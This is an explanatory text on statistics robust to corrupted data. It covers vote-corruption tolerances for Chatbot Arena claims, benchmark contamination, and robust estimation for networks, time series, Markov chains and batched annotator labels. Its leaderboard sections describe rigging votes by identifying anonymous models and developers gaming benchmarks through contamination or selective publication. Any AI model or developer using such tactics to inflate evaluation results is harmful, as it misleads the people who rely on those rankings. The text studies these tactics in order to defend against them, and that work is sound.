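| 0.2 | about 200 | 757 | 359 |
| 0.1 | about 340 | 835 | 407 |
| 0.05 | about 640 | 828 | 408 |

Small bets take longer to produce a claim but eventually tolerate more corruption. Because the best bet size depends on the unknown win rate, Khosravi and Huo divide the starting money among 14 gamblers with bets from 1 down to 0.011. To check whether the claim withstands b corrupted votes, they lower the logarithm of each gambler's wealth by b times the correction for one corrupted vote at that gambler's bet size, then see whether the gamblers' total wealth is still at least 20.

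With a win rate of ½ + δ and no ties, each new vote lets the conclusion tolerate nearly 2δ more forged votes or nearly δ more altered ones. At a 60% win rate, it tolerates nearly one more forged vote for every five votes cast. No valid method can tolerate noticeably more, because an attacker who forges a share 2δ of the votes can give two equally good models this win rate.

If the models or the voters change over time, the claim means only that A had an advantage at some point. Khosravi and Huo give another version for the claim that A has been better on average so far. It uses a different formula for the wealth, and its tolerances are slightly lower when there are many ties.

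### Results on Chatbot Arena

Khosravi and Huo computed tolerances for 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. About 36% were ties. The table shows some of the most frequently compared pairs, counting a tie as half a win:

| Claim | Votes | Win rate | Forged votes tolerated | Altered votes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 57.7% | 2,056 | 1,009 |
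| Claude 3 Opus over Llama 3 70B | 11,971 | 55.4% | 1,053 | 517 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet over Claude 3 Haiku | 6,751 | 53.0% | 214 | 104 |
| Claude 3 Opus over GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 7,190 | 51.5% | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo over Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 50.5% | no claim | no claim |

Requiring the interval to be valid at all times lowers the tolerance for forged votes only slightly here. An ordinary 95% interval, computed once at the end, would still favour Llama 3 70B over Llama 3 8B after allowing for 2,139 forged votes, 4% more than with the always-valid interval.

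Certifying a whole leaderboard means testing many claims at once, so each claim needs stronger evidence. Using the last 120 days of votes, Khosravi and Huo could certify 613 of the 16,512 possible claims that one model is better than another. Most pairs had no votes in that period. The claim that GPT-4o is better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not among the 613, although it held with up to 53 forged votes when tested alone.

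They then simulated attacks by resampling real votes from three close pairs, with the attacker promoting the slightly weaker model. The table shows how often each method wrongly certified that model as better:

| Method | No attack | 100 forged votes in a burst | 400 forged votes in a burst | 100 losses changed to wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval, recomputed every 50 votes | 7% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
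| Betting without a correction | 0% | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| Betting with a limit on each record | 1% | 13% | 28% | 100% |
| Tolerance for forged votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Tolerance for altered votes | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The method with a limit on each record failed even though the researchers set its limit using the true number of corrupted votes. They simulated the attacks because logs of real attacks aren't public.

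The approach also works for benchmarks with fixed questions, where a developer may have trained a model on some of the answers. The tolerance for altered records is the right measure here because the developer can know every question in advance. Khosravi and Huo tested models from 2025 and 2026 on five difficult benchmarks with 446 to 1,000 questions each. When they made all the claims on a benchmark at once, they couldn't certify the order of the top two models on any of the five. No claim within a top five withstood more than 7 contaminated questions.

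Developers can also gain an advantage without corrupting any records, by testing many private versions of a model and publishing the best. To allow for V versions, the platform raises the threshold from 20 to 20V. With a bet of 0.2, allowing for 27 versions lowers the tolerance by about 35 forged votes. In a simulation where none of the 27 versions was better than its opponent, publishing the best one led to a false claim 52% of the time with the original threshold and 2.5% with the raised one.

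### Judging whether an attacker could reach the number

A tolerance of 2,056 votes is reassuring only if an attacker is unlikely to corrupt that many. Readers still have to make an assumption about the attacker, but they can make it after seeing the result, and they needn't all make the same one. A reader who thinks at most 5% of the 5,000 votes in the worked example could be forged compares 250 with 757 and accepts the claim, while one who suspects the platform's own staff of editing the database might not. Readers have to make the same kind of judgement about the certified radius of a network's prediction.

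*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that an attacker can identify which model wrote an anonymous answer with over 95% accuracy for most models. In simulations on past Chatbot Arena votes, moving the second-ranked model to first place took about 700 rigged votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took about 3,100. To cast those votes, the attacker had to submit about 45,000 and 206,000 questions, respectively, because the target model appears in only a small share of comparisons.

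These vote counts aren't directly comparable with the tolerance for a single pair, because the attacker could vote whenever the target model appeared, against any opponent. Only 0.8% of the 1.8 million votes were between Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B. An attacker who met that pair as often as ordinary users did would need to ask about 250,000 questions to cast 2,056 votes on it, unless they could write votes directly to the database.

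The tolerance is a number of votes, and one person may cast many votes through multiple accounts. A given tolerance is therefore more reassuring on a site where accounts are hard to create. When the 2025 study appeared, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. It reported that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

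An attacker can also suppress a true claim. For example, 1,986 forged losses for Llama 3 70B against Llama 3 8B, about as many votes as the tolerance, would leave the platform unable to make any claim about the pair. The lack of a claim therefore doesn't show that two models are equally good. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who stops genuine votes from reaching the platform.

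## What fails when the data is not independent?

Most of the earlier guarantees assume that records are independent and that corrupting one record does not affect the others. Conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, but time-ordered data usually violates that too. In networks, time series and data from repeat contributors, one corrupted unit can affect many records. The analyst therefore has to decide whether to count corrupted units or corrupted records before setting a cap on ε.

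### Networks

In the Erdős–Rényi model, each pair of a network's n nodes is linked with probability p, independently of all other pairs. The analyst wants to estimate p from one observed network. An adversary controls a fraction ε of the nodes and can add or remove any link that involves at least one of them.

With 1,000 nodes and ε = 1%, the adversary controls 10 nodes and about 2% of the possible links, because each link has two ends. Every honest node could link to any of those 10, so the adversary can alter the degree (number of links) of every node.

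*Robust Estimation for Random Graphs* (Acharya, Jain and colleagues, 2022) shows that the standard estimators fail here. Suppose that honest nodes link to each other with probability p = 0.5, and that 1% of nodes are bad and link to everyone. The observed density of links rises to 0.51, which is 14 standard errors too high. Using the median degree doesn't help much, because each honest node gains about five links from the bad nodes. This moves the median, as a share of possible links, by 0.005, whereas 1% of bad nodes would move it by only 0.0002 if the degrees were independent.

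Removing the nodes with the most and fewest links stops this attack, but the adversary can instead give every bad node an ordinary degree. A link between two bad nodes counts towards both their degrees, so bad nodes that link only to honest ones produce more links in total than the same degrees normally would. This makes the density too high by about pε². The error doesn't shrink as the network grows, and with p = 0.5 and ε = 1% it exceeds the sampling error in networks of more than about 14,000 nodes.

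Acharya and colleagues do better with a spectral method, which resembles the filter for high-dimensional means:

1. Write the network as a matrix with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 for every other pair, and subtract the observed density from each entry.
2. Find the matrix's top eigenvector. If the eigenvalue is larger than honest links would produce, the bad nodes carry much of the eigenvector's weight.
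3. Remove a node at random, favouring nodes with large entries in the eigenvector, and repeat.
4. Once the eigenvalue is small enough, trim the nodes with the most unusual degrees and report the density of what remains.

The table compares the errors due to corruption for a million nodes, with p = 0.5, ε = 1% and constants ignored:

| Estimator | Order of the error | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Overall density, or median degree | ε | 0.01 |
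| Median after trimming | ε | 0.01 |
| Density after trimming | ε² | 0.0001 |
| Spectral method | ε√(p(1−p) log(1/ε)/n) | 0.00001 |
| Best possible | ε√(p(1−p)/n) | 0.000005 |

The last two errors shrink as the network grows. Each node has n − 1 possible links, so a larger network makes it easier to notice a node whose links don't look random. The lower bound holds even if the adversary acts without seeing the network.

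The proof for the spectral method requires ε below 1/60, and its error bound is too loose for sparse networks. Suppose a million people have 10 contacts each on average. If 1% of them link to everyone, the average rises to about 20,000 and the median to about 10,000. *Improved Robust Estimation for Erdős-Rényi Graphs* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time method that works for sparse networks and for any ε below one half. Ignoring constants, its error in this example is about 0.13 contacts.

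In a random network, the number of links touching any small set of nodes is close to what the average degree predicts. If two networks both have this property and differ only in the links of a few nodes, their average degrees must be close. The analyst can therefore look for any network with this property that the adversary could have turned into the observed one. The bound weakens as ε approaches one half, by a factor of up to 1/(1 − 2ε)⁴, which is 625 at ε = 40%.

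### Corrupted moments in a time series

In a linear dynamical system, the state at time t + 1 is a matrix A times the state at time t, plus noise. To learn A, the analyst regresses each state on the one before it, so each transition gives one regression equation. A corrupted state spoils two of these equations, as the outcome of one and the starting point of the next, so corrupting 5% of the time points can spoil 10% of the regression data. If the model used the last five states, each corrupted point would spoil six equations.

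Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026), in *RobustLDS*, prove an error bound for learning A from one series. Their method discards transitions with very large values, then fits A together with a penalised error term for each transition, much as R³M does for votes. For n variables, T time points, s of them bad, and a matrix A with k non-zero entries, the error is of order

√(k/T) + √(ns/T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The error here is the square root of the summed squared errors in A's entries. With 50 variables and 1% corruption, the second term is about 0.7 however long the series is. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi think this is too pessimistic for an analyst who needs only A. By analogy with independent data, the term should scale with s/T instead of its square root.

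The theorem holds only if the system is stable, the analyst knows s, and the adversary chooses which times to corrupt without looking at the data. As stated, it also requires T to exceed k²s. With k = 150, as in the paper's experiments, it covers only corruption rates below 0.005%.

The experiments tested corruption levels up to 10%, with 50 variables and up to 800 time points. Most of the robust methods improved as the series got longer. The best method at 10% corruption jointly selected which time points to discard and dropped every transition involving them, but it has no proven error bound.

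### When slow mixing matters

Many sequences come from a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the present one. Its mixing time is roughly the number of steps until its state barely depends on where it started. If a chain mixes slowly, nearby observations repeat much of the same information.

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) studies temporal-difference learning, a standard way to estimate a fixed policy's long-run reward. Each observed reward has probability ε of being replaced by an adversary. The ordinary algorithm then converges to (1 − ε) times the right answer plus ε times a vector that the adversary controls, so the adversary can make it converge to anything.

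Their robust version keeps only every τ-th observation, with τ large enough to make the remaining ones nearly independent. It divides them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, an estimator called the median of means. With probability 1 − δ, its error for N observations is at most a constant times

√ε + √(τ log(N/δ)/N)

for data on a scale of about 1. Slow mixing increases the sampling term but not the corruption term. With 100 million rewards, a mixing time of 100 and 95% confidence, τ is about 3,300, which leaves some 30,000 observations. Ignoring the constant, the sampling term is 0.027, compared with 0.0005 for independent rewards. The corruption term is 0.1 at ε = 1% in both cases. The theorem needs at least about 40 million rewards in this example, and it never covers an ε above about 2%.

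The corruption term is unavoidable. Maity and Mitra prove that no method can guarantee an error below order ρ√ε/(1 − γ), where ρ is the standard deviation of the rewards, ε is the fraction of corrupted data, and γ is the discount factor per step. With γ = 0.99, ρ = 1 and 1% corruption, that is about 10, while a policy that earns 1 per step has a value of 100. Their proof uses independently drawn states, so it doesn't settle whether the error has to depend on the mixing time in the way it does.

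In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) extend the approach to Q-learning, which learns the best policy instead of evaluating a given one. Mixing again affects only the sampling term. The corruption term is now of order √ε/(λ(1 − γ)), where λ is the share of steps spent on the least-tried combination of state and action. Their lower bound doesn't contain λ, so if λ is 0.1%, the two bounds differ by a factor of 1,000. If the clean rewards contain no noise, the median reward for each combination is exactly right and the corruption term disappears.

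Both results assume that each reward has the same chance of being corrupted. An attacker who can choose when to corrupt rewards, for example by forging votes in bursts, breaks this assumption. Such an attacker could also use the whole corruption budget on rarely tried actions.

For more general dependent data, *Robust Nonparametric Methods for α-Mixing Sequences via Median-of-Means* (Lovas and Tukora, 2026) applies the median of means to consecutive blocks of a single series. Its bounds hold if a small enough fraction of the blocks is bad, but one bad value can ruin a whole block. In a series of 10,000 values with blocks of 100, 50 well-placed bad values, only 0.5% of the data, ruin half the blocks. Shorter blocks would limit this damage, but their averages are noisier. The bounds also depend on how fast the dependence fades, which analysts rarely know and can't easily estimate from one series.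 An interval for such data therefore needs an assumed limit on the dependence as well as a cap on corruption.

Slow mixing can also multiply the corruption error if the attacker controls where the chain goes. In *On Algorithmic Robustness of Corrupted Markov Chains*, Gaitonde and Mossel (2025) consider someone who follows random links from one web page to the next. The long-run share of time spent on each page, called the stationary distribution, measures the page's importance. If an attacker makes one page link only to itself, the visitor eventually gets stuck there, so that page can take the entire distribution.

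PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search ranking, limits this damage by restarting from a random page with some probability δ at each step. The restarts distort the distribution by up to order δ/g, where g is the spectral gap, a number that is small when the chain mixes slowly. If all pages are of roughly similar importance, and a fraction ε of them has arbitrary links, the corruption adds an error of order ε/δ. Frequent restarts reduce the effect of the corruption but increase the distortion. The best compromise is a δ of about √(εg), which gives a total error of order

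√(ε/g)

apart from logarithmic factors. With ε = 0.01%, this is 0.01 for a chain with g = 1 but 0.1 for one with g = 0.01.

### Labels that come in groups

Suppose that 1,000 annotators write 100,000 labels, and the busiest 20 of them write 30,000. If those 20 are dishonest, 2% of the annotators have corrupted 30% of the labels. A guarantee stated per label must then allow for 30% of the labels being corrupted. The analyst can reduce this to 2% by using the same number of labels from each annotator. If the other 980 annotators wrote about 71 labels each, this discards only 29% of the data.

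Grouping labels by annotator also helps limit the effect of corruption. If each annotator labels 100 randomly chosen items and the true rate of "yes" is 50%, an honest annotator's rate will be within about 15 percentage points of that, so an annotator who always answers "yes" stands out. If 2% of annotators do so, the average over all labels moves by 1 percentage point, but the median of the annotators' rates moves by only about 0.13 percentage points.

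Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, prove a general version of this. Each source supplies a batch of k records, and an ε fraction of the batches is arbitrary. If all honest records come from one distribution, the best possible error is of order ε/√k, compared with ε if the analyst ignores the grouping. If two candidate distributions differ by a small amount α, whole batches from them differ by about α√k. An adversary who controls an ε fraction of the batches can therefore disguise one distribution as the other only if α is at most about ε/√k.

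Bad batches are hard to find when the data has many possible values. A person who types 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 uses at most 1% of it, so even an honest batch looks very different from the overall distribution. Qiao and Valiant's main method takes time exponential in the number of possible values. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a polynomial-time method. It looks for a set of values, such as a group of words, whose share in some batches is too far from the median share. It then deletes batches at random, favouring those that deviate most. Each deleted batch is bad with probability at least 95%.

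Their error bound is 100ε√(log(1/ε)/k), for ε up to 40%. Because of the factor of 100, when ε = 2% the bound beats pooling all the records only if each batch has at least about 10,000 records. In simulations, the method did much better than the bound and was nearly as accurate as a method given a list of the bad batches. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (2020) extends the approach to classification.

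### Sources with different corruption rates

An analyst may trust some sources more than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, assume that each record i is bad with its own known probability λᵢ. For the mean of data within a distance r of the origin, they prove that the best possible squared error is of order

r² × (1/N(t) + t²), at the best choice of t

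where N(t) is the number of records whose λᵢ is at most t. The analyst can achieve this by choosing a threshold t, discarding every record above it and averaging the rest.

Suppose a company has 2,500 labels from its staff, 1% of them bad, and 100,000 from a crowd, 10% of them bad. With r = 1 and constants ignored, the staff labels alone give an error of about √(0.0004 + 0.0001) = 0.022. Adding the crowd labels raises the error to about 0.1, so the company should discard them, even though they make up 98% of its data.

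The same order holds for the mean of normal data with one variable. With d variables, the upper and lower bounds on the squared error differ by a factor of √d, so discarding may not be the best choice. Chaudhuri and colleagues also tried giving less reliable records smaller weights instead of dropping them, and this did better in some simulations.

The analyst needs only upper limits that are within a constant factor of the exact rates. The model also assumes that records are corrupted independently. This assumption fits occasional errors better than an attacker who compromises one trusted staff member and alters everything that person wrote.

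### When honest people disagree

The gain from grouping depends on honest sources having the same distribution, but people use different words, hold different opinions and make different mistakes. Qiao and Valiant allow for this by letting each honest source's distribution lie within total-variation distance η of the target. They prove that no method can then guarantee an error below

2η + ε/√(2k)

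even with unlimited sources, where the error is the sum of the differences over all possible values. For a yes-or-no label, the error in the rate is half of this. With η = 0.05, ε = 2% and k = 100, that is 5 percentage points from disagreement and 0.07 from the attack. Collecting more labels from each source reduces only the second number.

In Markov data too, honest sources that differ from the rest can do as much damage as attackers. *Robust estimation of a Markov chain transition matrix from multiple sample paths* (Leskelä and Dreveton, 2025) estimates the probabilities of moving between states by counting the moves in many separate sequences. If 1% of the sequences are arbitrary and the chain spends 10% of its time in the rarest state, the paper's bound on the error rises by 0.4, where the largest possible error is 2. If that 1% instead consists of honest sequences with very different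 transition probabilities, the bound also rises by up to 0.4.

Qiao and Valiant's bound covers the worst case, in which all the honest sources lean the same way. But even a small honest minority whose answers differ from the rest can add uncertainty. Suppose 900 annotators answer "yes" to half of their items, while 100 others answer "yes" to 90%. The average rate among honest annotators is 54% if everyone is honest, but 50% if the 100 are attackers. The labels are identical in both cases, so an analyst who can't rule out 10% corruption needs an interval that contains both values.

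A method that removes unusual sources would delete the 100 annotators and report 50%. If those annotators were honest, the reported rate is wrong by only 4 percentage points for the whole population, but by 40 points for the minority who were removed, and it is exactly right for everyone else. A test of average accuracy would barely detect this error.

More data from each person can make this worse. A difference of 5 percentage points is one standard deviation when people write 100 labels each, but ten standard deviations when they write 10,000. A filter that assumes a common distribution will then remove people for small, genuine differences. The analyst can widen the range that counts as normal by η, but attackers can then shift the average by up to about εη more.

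Trusted records can help distinguish a minority from an attack only if they include the minority. If the company checks the 100 annotators against labels from staff who all belong to the majority, the annotators will fail the check whether or not they are honest.
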